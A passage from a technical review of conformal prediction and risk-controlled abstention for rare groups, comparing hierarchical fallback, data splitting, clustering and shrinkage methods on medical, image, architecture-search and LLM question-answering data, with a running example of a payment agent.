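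The experiments grouped rare diagnoses in a single step, either by body system (21 groups) or by how life-threatening they are (five levels), instead of moving up the ICD-10 tree. The data came from intensive-care patients at one Boston hospital, divided into three datasets with 356, 423 and 1,054 possible diagnoses. The third dataset used three-digit ICD-10 codes, and the other two used broader categories. With 1,000 calibration patients, most diagnoses were rare or absent. In the third dataset, only 313 of the 1,054 diagnoses appeared, and about 17 of those had ten or more patients.

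Papaioannou and colleagues compared their method with a single threshold for all diagnoses, a separate threshold for each, and clusters of diagnoses with similar scores. The table shows average coverage over 50 repetitions, with a 90% target, for diagnoses with one to nine calibration patients. The average prediction set size for all patients is in brackets.

| Method | 356 diagnoses | 423 diagnoses | 1,054 diagnoses |
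|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 72.1% (12.0) | 76.8% (17.0) | 79.3% (27.9) |
| Separate thresholds | 66.8% (16.3) | 65.5% (20.3) | 62.6% (21.4) |
| Clusters | 72.2% (12.0) | 76.6% (16.9) | 79.3% (27.8) |
| Fallback to severity | 77.0% (17.0) | 77.5% (18.4) | 80.6% (33.9) |
| Fallback to body system | 77.7% (33.2) | 81.6% (31.0) | 82.6% (67.8) |

Falling back to body system raised coverage of rare diagnoses by three to six points compared with using a single threshold, but it made the prediction sets roughly two to three times as large. Coverage of rare diagnoses still stayed well below the 90% target. Diagnoses with at least ten patients kept their guarantee, with coverage of about 92% to 93%. Raising m from 10 to 20 changed very little.

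The improvement over separate thresholds seems overstated. By the usual convention, a diagnosis with fewer than nine calibration patients has an infinite 90% conformal threshold, so it belongs in every prediction set and its coverage is 100%. The baseline instead missed many rare diagnoses and left out those with no calibration patients. Had it followed the convention, each set in the smallest dataset would have contained more than 300 of the 356 diagnoses, which would have fixed the poor coverage but made the sets too large to be useful to a doctor.

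Comparing the fallback with a single threshold is fairer, but it doesn't show why coverage improved. Larger sets catch more rare diagnoses whether or not the groups make medical sense. A simple rule that adds diagnoses until their estimated probabilities reach 90% had nearly the same average coverage over all diagnoses as the body-system fallback. On the smallest dataset, the simple rule reached 64.1% with sets of 17.3 diagnoses, while the fallback reached 65.5% with sets of 33.2. Papaioannou and colleagues stress that the simple rule has no guarantee. A test with random groups or with sets of equal size would show whether the medical hierarchy itself helps.

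More calibration data mainly made the sets smaller. With 2,000 patients instead of 1,000, the average set under the body-system fallback shrank from 67.8 to 51.7 diagnoses in the largest dataset, while average coverage over all diagnoses stayed at about 66% to 67%.

### Falling back straight to the global threshold

Some systems skip the intermediate levels. *Coverage You Can Steer* (Brandimarte, Aranjuelo and colleagues, 2026) studies a program that searches for neural networks small enough to run on cheap devices. Training every candidate would take too long, so a simple model predicts how good each one will be. The program adds an offset to the prediction to get an upper bound and discards the candidate if this bound is too low. An error occurs when a candidate is better than its upper bound.

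In one version, the program builds networks layer by layer and keeps a separate offset for each depth. A depth with at least ten calibration cases gets an offset from its own data. Any other depth uses the global offset, which is computed from networks of all depths. The threshold of ten is again fixed, and it is enough for a 10% error budget but not for 5%, which needs 19 cases. Brandimarte and colleagues test both budgets.

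Falling back directly from a sparse depth group to a single offset for all networks is risky here because that offset was found to cover shallow networks too often and deep networks too rarely. Every network passes through the shallow stages but only some reach the deepest, so the deepest groups are the most likely to be sparse. The fallback therefore tends to give them an offset that is too small. A hierarchy could first pool networks of similar depth, such as 17 to 20 layers, which probably have more in common than networks of 3 and 20 layers.

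*Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) found in experiments that, as subgroups became sparser, a global threshold kept prediction sets small but left large differences in coverage between subgroups. Methods that tried to equalise the subgroups became increasingly conservative.

In the hardware search, each depth starts with the global offset, and the program adjusts that depth's offset after each evaluation there. With a 10% error budget, an error raises the offset by 0.045 and a success lowers it by 0.005, so the offset stays level on average when one case in ten is an error. In the long run, the error rate at each depth approaches 10%, even if the candidates keep changing.

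The correction is slow for rare groups because each depth learns only from its own cases. After T cases, the gap between the observed error rate and the budget equals the distance the offset has moved divided by 0.05 × T. If an offset has to rise by 0.2, the gap is 40 percentage points after ten cases and four points after 100.

Learning this way is acceptable for the program because an error usually means losing one promising design. A payment agent that started with the global threshold and corrected it afterwards would have to make wrong payments to new payees before the threshold became strict enough.

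## Whether the data may choose the level of grouping

The count-based fallback moves a group up the hierarchy when it has too few labelled cases. That count comes from the same calibration set as the threshold, so chance affects both the level of grouping and the threshold. A group tends to lose its own threshold when the calibration set happens to contain few of its cases, and the coarser pool used instead then also underrepresents that group. Aldirawi and Guo avoid this problem in their exact guarantees by assuming that the groups are fixed in advance.

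### How merging on a count distorts the pool

Suppose a rare group makes up 10% of all cases, the calibration set has 100 cases and the error budget is 10%. The group needs at least nine calibration cases for its own threshold, so the operator merges it with everything else when it has fewer. The calibration set contains ten rare cases on average, but fewer than nine in 32% of draws. In those draws, rare cases make up only 6.7% of the merged pool on average, although they still make up 10% of new cases.

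The mismatch does harm when rare cases are harder than the rest. At the extreme, every rare case scores higher than every common one. The pool's conformal threshold is the 91st smallest of the 100 scores. If the pool has seven rare cases, this is the 91st of 93 common scores, so the threshold covers on average 91/94, or 96.8%, of new common cases and no new rare ones. Overall coverage is 0.9 × 96.8%, or about 87%, below the 90% target.

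Always merging the two groups would avoid this problem. When a calibration set has ten or more rare cases, the merged threshold lies among the rare scores and average coverage is above 90%, which makes up for the lower coverage in sets with fewer. The count-based rule never merges when there are ten or more, so it uses the merged threshold only in sets where average coverage is too low. Averaged over all calibration sets, including those in which both groups keep their own thresholds, the rule's coverage is just over 89%.

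The distortion is largest when a group's expected count is near the cutoff. The office agent has eight payments to new payees among its 60 payments and needs 19 to treat them as a separate group. If their true share is 8 in 60, a calibration set would reach 19 only about once in 5,000 draws. The agent would almost always merge them, so letting the count decide would cause almost no distortion. If a third of payments went to new payees, the expected count would be 20. The agent would then merge in about a third of draws, and in those draws the pool would contain about 16 payments to new payees on average instead of 20.

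Choosing a level by the threshold it produces is riskier than choosing it by how much data it has. Suppose the company computes a threshold at each of the agent's four levels and uses the one that lets the agent act most often. It will tend to pick a threshold that is loose by luck. If each threshold has a 5% chance of exceeding its budget, the chosen one can have up to a 20% chance.

One remedy is to certify every group the rule could end up with. The thresholds then all hold at once with probability 1−δ, and the company can choose among them however it likes. This takes more data, because merging neighbouring levels of the agent's hierarchy can produce ten final groups. At α = δ = 0.05, each would need 104 cases with no errors let through, compared with 80 when the company fixes three final groups in advance. The remedy also requires the high-probability guarantee, because a guarantee that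 holds on average over all calibration sets need not hold for those in which a particular group was chosen.

### Choosing the levels on separate data

In *Conditional Validity for Adaptive Modality Acquisition* (August 2026), Melika Baghi proves that the data may choose the levels if other data set the thresholds. Her corollary on data-adaptive coarsening works as follows:

1. Fix the hierarchy in advance and split the calibration set into a selection part and a guarantee part.
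2. Using only the selection part, assign each narrow group to the finest level that has enough cases there.
3. Put all narrow groups with the same assignment into one final group. A group that keeps its own level does not count towards any coarser one.
4. Set each final group's threshold using only the guarantee part.

The proof treats the selection part as fixed, which also fixes the grouping without using the guarantee part. The guarantee-part cases in each final group are therefore still exchangeable with a new case from that group, so ordinary group-conditional calibration applies. In the example above, the group would average ten cases per 100 in the guarantee part whether or not the selection part led to a merge.

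The same argument covers groups that an algorithm finds. *Conditional Performance Guarantee for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses it for groups learned on one split of the data and calibrated on another. *Adaptive Uncertainty Quantification for Generative AI* (2024) instead fits a decision tree to the calibration scores themselves, so that each branch becomes a group. Since the new case had no part in building the tree, it may not be exchangeable with the calibration cases in its branch. The proposed fix is a tree-building method designed to be robust to adding one more observation.

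After the data are split, a group can have enough cases in the selection part but too few in the guarantee part. The system must then abstain, because merging the group at that point would let the guarantee data choose the grouping, which the split was meant to prevent. The cutoff for selecting a group therefore needs a margin. To have a 95% chance of at least nine cases in the guarantee part, a group needs an expected count there of about 15.

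A group needs even more data if the budget applies to errors among executed actions. Baghi's rule for that rate splits each group's guarantee data in half, chooses a threshold on one half and tests it once on the other. At α = δ = 0.1, the test needs 22 executed cases without an error. If the guarantee data is itself half of the group's data, only a quarter reaches the final test, so the group would need about 88 such cases in total.

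Operators can often avoid the first split, because counting cases requires no labels. The company could choose its levels from an unlabelled log of earlier proposals and keep every labelled case for the thresholds. The corollary doesn't require the selection data to resemble the guarantee data. A poor forecast of group sizes leads to unnecessary abstention or needlessly coarse groups, but the certificates remain valid.

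Baghi measured what coarser groups can recover in a system that recognises physical activities from body-worn sensors and decides which sensors to read. Each combination of sensors was a group, which gave about 26 groups with five sensors. The table shows the share of cases answered.

| Grouping | Each group has its own δ | All groups share δ |
|---|---|---|
| Exact combination of sensors | 51% | 10% |
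| Number of missing sensors | 87% | 61% |

With eight sensors and about 160 combinations, exact grouping answered no cases, while grouping by the number of missing sensors answered 74% of cases with an error rate of 0.4%. These comparisons use levels fixed in advance, so they show how much a coarser level can help but do not test a rule that lets the data choose the level. The coarser certificate is also weaker because it covers, for example, everyone with two missing sensors as a single group, regardless of which two are missing.

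### A second chance at a coarser level

HG-CRC, the hierarchical method that Salem and colleagues published in July 2026, lets the data affect the level in another way. It tests each question at its narrowest group, or leaf, and gives it further chances at coarser groups up to the root, so the level at which a question is decided depends on thresholds computed from the calibration data.

The score is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives its chosen option, so a high score means low confidence. All levels use this score and the same proposed answer, so the model answers exactly when the score is at or below the loosest certified threshold on the path from leaf to root. Salem and colleagues call the leaf-first order critical. The order matters during calibration, but once the thresholds are set, it changes only which group's certificate applies.

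Suppose a parent group has 1,000 calibration questions. The leaf thresholds accept 600, of which 12 (2%) are answered wrongly, and reject 400, of which 68 (17%) would be answered wrongly. The error rate over all 1,000 is 8%, with an upper 95% limit of about 9.6%, so a parent calibrated on its full group could accept everything under a 10% error budget. Its certificate would hold for the 1,000 questions together, but the parent decides only the 400 that the leaves have rejected, and it would get 17% of those wrong.

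The method removes this mismatch through residual calibration, which calibrates a parent only on the questions left unanswered at the subgroup level. The parent's threshold then has to meet the 10% budget among the 400 hard questions. If no threshold does, the method answers none of them at the parent level.

### Three versions of the guarantee

Residual calibration raises a new problem because the leaf thresholds determine which questions are used to calibrate the parent. If the same questions are used to set both thresholds, the parent's calibration questions, unlike a new question, have influenced which questions reach the parent. Salem and colleagues describe three versions of their method, which handle this problem differently.

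The split version gives each level of the hierarchy its own part of the calibration data. The leaf thresholds then come from other questions than the parent's, so they act as a fixed filter on the parent's data. Salem and colleagues state that, with probability at least 1−δ, every group's error rate is within budget on the questions that this group itself answers. (Their search for the loosest threshold leaves a gap in the proof, discussed below.)

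The augmented version reuses all the data but recomputes the leaf thresholds with the new question included, so that old and new questions affect them equally. Salem and colleagues use this version as an intermediate step in their theory and do not run it. Running it would require a new calibration for every question. It would also require knowing whether the model's answer is right, since the thresholds depend on error counts, so a real system would have to try both possibilities. The proof also has a weak step, because it shows only that the questions are exchangeable but then applies a binomial confidence limit, which requires independent cases.

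The in-sample version, which Salem and colleagues used in their main experiments, reuses all the data and does not adjust the thresholds. Its guarantee has an extra term, ε, the probability that including the new question in the calibration would change the decision about that question. With k groups, the stated chance that some group exceeds its budget rises from δ to δ + kε.

They estimated ε by removing one calibration question at a time. On average, a decision changed less than 0.5% of the time, so with five groups the bound on the failure probability rises from 5% to at most 7.5%. On ARC Challenge, the set of 1,172 science questions used in the main test, the largest estimate was 34%, which is too large for the bound to be informative. The proof also doesn't justify adding ε to the failure probability. It only limits the change in a group's error rate to at most ε divided by the share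 of questions that the group answers, and even a small change can push the error rate above 10%.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Conformal Calibration under Recursive Selection*, give an exact example in which reusing calibration data breaks a guarantee. They study decisions made in stages, where each stage calibrates on the cases that passed the stage before. In the example, 40 numbers come from a uniform distribution. The first stage should keep the lower half of new numbers, and the second should keep the upper half of those, so 25% should pass both. When both stages use the same 40 numbers, only 10/41, or 24.4%, pass. This happens because the number that set the first threshold stays in the data for the second stage, even though no new number can set that threshold. Dropping it from the second stage's data raises the pass rate to 11/41, or 26.8%, and restores the guarantee.

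The error in this example is of order 1/N, where N is the number of calibration cases. Refitting the scoring model on earlier calibration cases between stages makes reuse much more harmful. In the worst case, the conformal threshold must then rise by one rank for each reused case, and if all the cases are reused, only an infinite threshold is safe. HG-CRC avoids this by keeping its score fixed, but its thresholds depend on errors as well as score ranks, and Yang and colleagues' exact correction does not apply directly.

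HG-CRC's reuse may err on the cautious side. Each leaf takes the loosest threshold that passes, so every looser threshold failed. When this happens, the calibration set tends to have more errors than usual just above the chosen threshold. Those questions go to the parent, so its calibration data tend to have a higher error rate than the rejected questions it will receive later.

### What splitting costs

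Using fresh data for each stage can nearly double the number of cases required. Suppose two stages should each pass 90% of the cases that reach them. If the score is fixed and both stages reuse the same data, the formulas of Yang and colleagues give finite thresholds with as few as 11 calibration cases. With fresh data, the first stage needs nine cases and the second needs nine that survive the first filter. Getting nine survivors takes about ten cases if the filter passes the expected 90%, so the total is about 19. One compromise is to reuse one batch across consecutive stages and take a new batch only when the score changes.

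Splitting the data modestly reduced participation in HG-CRC. Salem and colleagues calibrated the split and in-sample versions on the same data in 200 random resamples. On ARC Challenge with a 10% budget, splitting reduced participation by 0.6 to 5.5 percentage points, depending on the model. On MMLU-Pro, a harder test with ten options per question, they had to raise the budget to 30% for the models to answer enough questions to compare, and splitting reduced participation by 2.2 to 4.9 points. In simulations, the reduction was about one point with two levels, and up to 14 points with three levels and a score that separated right from wrong answers poorly.

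They found no significant difference in safety between the versions, but say that 200 resamples cannot prove the two equivalent. They still prefer the in-sample version because it answers more often. But for a system that moves money, it seems reasonable to give up a few points of participation to remove a term that can reach 34%.

### Results on science questions

The results in the previous section came from the in-sample version. With a single threshold, 9–11% of splits went over budget. The in-sample version cut this to zero for Qwen and Llama and to 3% for Gemma, but participation fell to about 48% for Qwen and Llama and 8% for Gemma.

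Much of this improvement comes from answering fewer questions. To check this, Salem and colleagues tightened the single threshold in each split until it allowed as many answers as the hierarchy did. They then recorded how often each group of questions (easy, medium and hard) was over budget. The last two columns of the table give the figure for the worst group.

| Model | Error rate, answering everything | Error rate, one threshold | Error rate, hierarchy | Worst group over budget, hierarchy | Worst group over budget, tightened single threshold |
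|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 12.6% | 7.0% | 1.8% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 6.7% | 2.0% | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 22.3% | 5.4% | 2.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% |

The tightened threshold protected the groups just as well as the hierarchy did, as Salem and colleagues acknowledge. At its ordinary setting, the single threshold had put the worst group over budget in 70% to 96% of splits (a range that includes the mixture-shift test described below), so hard questions were at real risk until the threshold was tightened. But the tightened threshold had to copy its participation from the hierarchy, and Salem and colleagues conclude that the hierarchy's advantage is that it finds a safe setting automatically.

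The results are so close because the groups are based on the same score that decides whether the model answers. A question counts as easy, medium or hard according to which third of the calibration scores it falls in, so the group adds no information beyond the score. Separate thresholds for the three groups can differ from a single threshold only by leaving a gap, for example by rejecting the upper part of the medium range and accepting the lower part of the hard range. With participation near 48%, the model probably answered most of the easy third and some of the medium third under the hierarchy, much as it would under a strict single threshold.

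The boundaries between the thirds also come from the calibration data, so here the data determine the groups as well as the level. The proofs assume that group membership is fixed. With 586 calibration questions, the boundaries move little from one split to the next, so breaking this assumption should have only a small effect.

The paper's main measure of group safety does not compare these groups. Salem and colleagues report a worst-group excess risk of zero for Qwen and Llama, which they interpret as every certified group meeting the budget in every split. But when Qwen answers everything, the reported excess is 2.6 points, which is its overall error rate of 12.6% minus the budget. The other two models follow the same pattern. The excess would have been larger if the measure had included the hard third on its own. The table above also shows that a difficulty group exceeded the budget in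 1% to 2.4% of splits, although sampling error in a small test group could explain that.

### When the mix of questions changes

Groups matter more when their proportions change after calibration. Salem and colleagues calibrated on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then tested on a mix that was 50% hard, 33% medium and 17% easy. They repeated the test with difficulty defined by another model's score, so that the score being thresholded no longer determined a question's group. The table shows how often the overall error rate exceeded 10%.

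| Model | One threshold | Separate thresholds | One threshold, difficulty from another model | Separate thresholds, difficulty from another model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 47% | 0% | 31% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 0% | 36% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 15% | 11% | 39% | 7% |

Separate thresholds clearly helped, and the last two columns show that they help even when difficulty is not derived from the model's own score. Qwen's average error rate under the shift was 9.9%, so close to the limit that nearly half of the splits (47%) went slightly over it.

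This experiment does not test the hierarchy, because the separate thresholds had no coarser level to fall back on and did not share δ. It supports using fine groups when each has plenty of data, but it does not show whether a second attempt at a coarser level is worthwhile.

MMLU-Pro could have tested that, because its questions come from 57 real subjects. But Qwen and Gemma got more than 56% of the questions wrong, and with a 10% budget they answered almost none. Llama answered 9.1% of questions with one threshold and about 2.7% with the hierarchy. Its worst-group excess was 1.4 points, which Salem and colleagues attribute to calibration groups that were too small.

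The paper's tests of robustness to wrong labels and to compressed models don't settle the matter either, because they appear to use the single-threshold baseline, not the hierarchy. With the original labels and the uncompressed model, the figures for Qwen in these tests are 84.9% participation and 11% of splits over budget, exactly those of the single threshold.

### Groups that use up δ without getting a threshold

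Salem and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. One of ARC Challenge's five groups, "science", contains every question and so duplicates the root. Adding just this duplicate to the single threshold lowered the share of splits over budget from 11% to 5.4%, because each of the two identical groups received half of δ and had to pass a stricter test. Adding the difficulty groups lowered the share to zero.

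Not dividing δ among the five groups raised the share of questions Qwen answered to 58.4%, and still no split went over budget. On MMLU-Pro, where the method tests many more groups, the same change raised the share of splits over budget from 0.6% to 14%, though the model answered fewer than 2% of questions in either case.

The division also makes the method's fixed minimum of 30 cases too low. With five groups, each group needs at least 44 cases without an error. With 15 groups, the most that Salem and colleagues expect after small groups are removed, each needs at least 55.

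Removing groups that are too small to get a threshold reduces the number of cases each remaining group needs, because fewer groups share δ. If two of the five groups have 35 cases each, dropping them lowers the requirement from 44 cases per group to 39. An operator can add groups from largest to smallest, stopping before the first group that would have too few cases for its share of δ.

But dropping a group is again merging based on a count, since its questions go to its parent. HG-CRC applies its minimum to the calibration set itself, even in the split version, so its proof for a fixed hierarchy doesn't cover dropping groups this way. Choosing the groups from separate data or an unlabelled log would fix this. The problem didn't arise in the ARC experiments because their groups were large. Raising the minimum from 25 to 100 changed nothing, and at 200 all three difficulty groups were dropped.

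### Searching for the loosest threshold that passes

Salem and colleagues divide δ among the groups but not among the 100 thresholds they test for each group. They describe their rule of taking the loosest passing threshold as monotone, which would make a further correction unnecessary. That holds for the joint error rate, but when the error rate is measured only among answered questions, a loose threshold can pass after a stricter one has failed.

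Suppose the score is useless and the true error rate is just above 10% at every threshold, so no threshold should pass. With α = δ = 0.1, a threshold passes if it admits 22 cases with no errors, 38 with at most one, or 52 with at most two. Each of these tests alone has a slightly under 10% chance of passing by luck. The chance that at least one passes is 14% for the first two tests and 17% for all three, and more thresholds would raise it further. A good score reduces the problem, because the error rate then climbs quickly and thresholds with error rates far above α hardly ever pass.

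The search therefore needs a correction, or a design that makes one unnecessary. Treating all 500 combinations of five groups and 100 thresholds as separate tests would double the minimum number of error-free cases from 44 to 88. Baghi describes two less demanding methods. Choosing the threshold on half of a group's data and testing it once on the other half needs no correction for the search, but leaves only half the cases for the final test.

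Her other method uses separate data to fix the order of the thresholds, then tests them in that order and stops at the first failure. It can select an unsafe threshold only if it wrongly passes the first unsafe one in the sequence, which happens with probability at most that group's share of δ. With five groups, the minimum would stay at 44 cases. But the first threshold in the sequence has to admit at least 44 cases, or the procedure will stop immediately.

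The uncorrected search might explain why the single threshold went over budget in up to 11% of splits when δ was 5%. Salem and colleagues attribute this to a loose confidence limit, but a loose limit would make the threshold more cautious, so it would go over budget less often.

The more likely cause is that they counted a violation whenever the error rate on the test half was above 10%, and the test half is as small as the calibration half. With δ at 5%, the rule stops where the calibration error rate is about 1.645 standard errors below 10%. The difference between the error rates of two equal halves has a standard deviation of √2 standard errors. The observed test rate will therefore exceed 10% about 12% of the time, which is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 1.645/√2, or 1.16.

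A rule that exactly meets its guarantee would thus appear over budget on roughly 12% of splits. The three models appeared over budget on 9% to 11%, so there is no sign that the single threshold broke its guarantee. The search could still have had a small effect, but detecting it would take a test set much larger than the calibration set, or a simulation with known true error rates.

The hierarchy did not exceed the error budget in any of the 500 splits. Salem and colleagues calculate that this result is compatible with a true excess rate of up to 0.6%, but all 500 splits reuse the same 1,172 questions, so this limit does not extend to a new set of questions. Qwen's error rate averaged 1.8% against a budget of 10%, so it could probably have answered many of the questions it declined and stayed within the budget.

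## Third position: borrow information from other groups

A rule that falls back to a coarser group either uses the other groups' data in full or ignores it. With 18 labelled payments to new payees, the office agent would use the threshold from all payments. With 19, it would use a threshold from new payees alone and ignore the other payments, although they are as informative as before. Supporters of the third position want related groups to count for more when they are more similar to the rare group and when the rare group has less data.

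A method can use cases from other groups to set the rare group's threshold or to improve the score. If they help set the threshold, the rare group's guarantee depends on how similar those groups are to it. If they only improve the score, the rare group keeps its guarantee, but it still needs enough cases of its own to set the threshold.

### Clusters of classes with similar scores

In *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes*, Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023) studied image classifiers, treating each class as a group. They wanted the prediction set to contain the right answer 90% of the time for each class. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, a single threshold gave 89.8% coverage overall, but coverage was 50.8% for water jugs and 99.2% for flamingos.

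Their method, clustered conformal prediction, pools classes whose scores behave alike, whatever the classes mean:

1. Split the calibration data at random into a clustering part and a threshold part.
2. In the clustering part, describe each class by a few quantiles of its scores, from the median up to the 1−α quantile.
3. Put classes with too few cases for this (fewer than nine at a 10% budget) into a "null" cluster.
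4. Sort the other classes into clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm that groups nearby points. Classes with more data have more influence.
5. In the threshold part, compute one conformal threshold for each cluster from all its cases.
6. Give the null cluster the threshold computed from all the cases in the threshold part.

Because the clusters and thresholds come from separate data, each cluster other than the null cluster has a valid coverage guarantee. The guarantee for a single class is weaker. If the score distributions of any two classes in a cluster differ by at most ε at every point, each class has coverage of at least 1−α−ε. This is because the cluster's distribution is an average of its classes' distributions, so it is within ε of each. But ε is unknown and can't be estimated reliably from a small class. With 20 cases, the largest gap between a class's observed and true distributions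 is typically 15 to 20 percentage points by chance alone.

The table shows the average distance between a class's coverage and 90%, in percentage points, with the average number of classes in a prediction set in brackets. The version of iNaturalist used here has photographs of 663 families of living things, some much more common than others. The score is one minus the probability that the model assigns to the class.

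| Average cases per class | 10 | 20 | 50 | 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, one threshold | 5.2 (1.9) | 5.2 (1.9) | 5.3 (1.9) | 5.2 (1.9) |
| ImageNet, separate thresholds | 7.7 (354.4) | 5.4 (23.0) | 3.4 (5.1) | 2.8 (4.2) |
| ImageNet, clusters | 4.9 (2.5) | 3.9 (2.7) | 3.1 (2.6) | 2.8 (2.7) |
| iNaturalist, one threshold | 7.0 (3.1) | 7.0 (3.1) | 7.0 (3.2) | 7.0 (3.2) |
| iNaturalist, separate thresholds | 8.7 (469.4) | 7.8 (364.0) | 5.8 (148.7) | 4.8 (55.3) |
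| iNaturalist, clusters | 6.9 (3.1) | 6.4 (3.4) | 5.7 (3.7) | 5.3 (3.8) |

Clusters help most at 20 to 50 cases per class, and they barely enlarge the sets. Results are similar on two other image collections, with 100 and 365 classes. With 20 cases per class on ImageNet, the paper's rule for choosing the settings produces broad clusters, about four for 1,000 classes, and uses 93% of the calibration data to find them.

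This measure counts excess coverage as an error, which makes separate thresholds look worse than they are. A class with an infinite threshold has 100% coverage, which counts as a ten-point gap. With ten cases per class on iNaturalist, the average set contains 469 of the 663 classes, so most of the 8.7-point gap must be excess coverage. However, Ding and colleagues also counted the classes whose coverage was at least ten points too low, and reported that this count behaved much like the average gap.

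The choice of score can matter as much as the clusters. With a score designed to even out coverage across images, a single threshold had a gap of only 2.6 points on ImageNet, but its prediction sets were much larger, at about 26 classes.

Clustering does little for the rarest classes. They go into the null cluster, which has no guarantee of its own, and their threshold is computed from all classes, even though most of those classes use a different threshold. Payments to new payees would go there too, because at a 5% budget a group needs 19 cases just in the part of the data used for clustering. Their threshold would come from all kinds of action, including calendar entries, so it would fit them less well than the payments threshold the agent finds by moving up its hierarchy.

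The method also never abstains for lack of data, because even the rarest class gets a threshold. An operator who wants the agent to abstain in such cases would have to block the null cluster. Ding and colleagues recommend a single threshold when most classes have fewer than ten cases, clusters when classes have around 20 to 75, and separate thresholds once the rarest class has about 100.

### When most classes are rare

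In *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025) studied data with a few common classes and many rare ones. They note that clustered conformal prediction in effect gives rare classes the ordinary pooled threshold. This probably explains why, in the hospital study by Papaioannou and colleagues, clustering did no better than a single threshold for rare diagnoses.

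One of their remedies keeps a single threshold but changes the score, dividing the model's probability for a class by that class's share of the training data. Suppose the model gives a common plant a probability of 50% and a rare one 1%. If the common plant makes up 5% of the training data and the rare one 0.01%, their scores are 10 and 100, so the rare plant ranks higher. With the true probabilities, no other method gives smaller sets on average for the same macro-coverage, the unweighted average of the classes' coverages.

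The table shows results at a 10% budget on Pl@ntNet-300K, a collection of plant photographs with 1,081 species.

| Method | Average set size | Species with coverage below 50% |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold, ordinary score | 1.57 | 421 |
| One threshold, adjusted score | 2.57 | 180 |
| Separate thresholds | 780 | 0 |

The adjusted score more than halves the number of badly covered species and adds one species to the average set. The counts are noisy because 69% of the species have fewer than ten test images, but summary measures were similar on a reduced dataset in which every species had 100.

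The score can also give extra weight to chosen classes. Doing this for 33 threatened species improved their coverage, with only slightly larger sets and no visible loss for other species. A company could similarly give extra weight to the actions where mistakes are most expensive.

Another remedy, Interp-Q, moves each class's threshold part of the way towards the pooled one:

class threshold used = τ × own threshold + (1 − τ) × pooled threshold.

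If a class has so few cases that its own threshold is infinite, the method replaces that threshold with 1, the highest possible score. Moving slightly away from separate thresholds, with τ at 0.99, shrinks the average set on Pl@ntNet from 780 species to 7.6. This is probably because the model gives rare species probabilities near zero, so their scores are just below 1 and a slightly lower threshold excludes most of them.

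Interp-Q guarantees overall coverage of at least 1−2α. The combined threshold is never below the lower of the two original thresholds. Each of these misses the true answer with probability at most α, so the probability that at least one misses it is at most 2α. Ding and colleagues constructed a case that comes close to this limit, but coverage on their real data was close to 1−α.

Copying Interp-Q into an agent's execution rule would be dangerous, because the agent would approve every action at a threshold of 1, just as it would at an infinite threshold. The agent would need to replace a missing threshold with the strictest possible value.

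Fuzzy is the method closest to borrowing by degrees. For each class, it computes a weighted quantile of all calibration scores, giving more weight to cases from similar classes. Rare classes have too few cases to compare their scores, so Fuzzy treats classes as similar if they have about the same number of training images. A further calibration on 5,000 held-out cases restores overall coverage of 1−α. Fuzzy did no better than the simpler Interp-Q.

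These guarantees hold on average over all cases, not for any particular rare class. They therefore need no assumption about similarity, although a poor choice of similar classes would make Fuzzy less useful. The methods have no built-in way to abstain when a class lacks data, and Interp-Q removes the infinite threshold that would have served as a warning.

### Improving the score and leaving the threshold alone

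Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018), in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*, used other groups to improve the score. Their data have two layers. Each subject, such as a patient, has a randomly drawn distribution, and several measurements are drawn from it. The relevant task is to predict the next measurement for a subject who already has some.

The simplest score is the distance between a measurement and the subject's own average. If measurements vary a lot, that average is unreliable, and the prediction interval must be wide. Dunn and colleagues replaced the subject's average with a James–Stein estimate, which pulls it towards the average over all subjects. The pull is stronger when the subject's measurements are noisy and when the subjects' averages lie close together.

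They simulated subjects with 20 measurements each and a 10% budget. The variance between subjects was 1, and the variance within a subject was either 1 or 100. Averaging 20 measurements divides the within-subject variance by 20, so the ideal weight on the subject's own average is

1 / (1 + 1/20) = 95% with variance 1, and 1 / (1 + 100/20) = 17% with variance 100.

The results fit this calculation. Shrinkage made almost no difference to the size of the intervals when the variance was 1, but made them consistently smaller when it was 100. Coverage was about 90% in all cases.

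Coverage stays at 90% even if the shrinkage is wrong. The method tries each candidate value for the next measurement, adds it to the subject's data, and recomputes the estimate. It treats the old measurements and the candidate alike, so the true value's score is equally likely to have any rank among the subject's scores. If the other subjects are misleading, the centre is wrong and the interval becomes wider.

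This is a guarantee for the subject's own measurements, which none of the class-based methods above offers for a rare class. But the threshold still uses only the subject's own data, so the usual minimum number of cases applies, and an agent should abstain when there are fewer.

For the office agent, the equivalent is to train the scoring model on all kinds of payment and calibrate it only on payments to new payees. Once the company has the 19 labelled cases needed for calibration, a better score would let the agent act more often without weakening the certificate.

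### Moving the threshold towards the pool

*SKILL.nb* (El Hattami, Chapados and Pal, 2026) applies shrinkage to the threshold itself. It describes software agents that use websites and save procedures to reuse later. A step in a saved procedure can be a plain-language instruction or program code. The system must decide, for example, when a step has worked often enough to become code. It compares the number of supporting past runs with a threshold, so here a high number favours acting.

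The system sets thresholds for groups of cases, such as one type of action on one family of sites:

1. For each candidate threshold, count the past cases in the group that it would have approved and that later failed validation. Divide by all the group's cases, which gives a joint rate.
2. Keep the candidate if an approximate upper confidence limit on this rate is within budget.
3. Among the candidates that pass, choose the one with the lowest maintenance cost.
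4. Average it with the pooled threshold. The group's own threshold gets a weight of n/(n + n₀), where n is the number of cases and n₀ is a constant.
5. Move the result to the nearest threshold that passed the group's own test.

Rafe and Das used the same weights in their survey experiment, but without the last step. That step keeps the pool from lowering the threshold below the lowest value that passed in the group. Since a higher threshold can only remove failures, the rule with that step might even support a high-probability certificate if the cases were independent and the confidence limit exact.

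El Hattami and colleagues do not claim this guarantee. They call the test a filter on past logs, because they search many thresholds and because websites change after calibration. The approximate limit is also slightly too lenient for small groups. At 95% confidence and a 5% budget, it accepts a group with 52 cases and no failures, while the exact binomial limit requires 59 cases.

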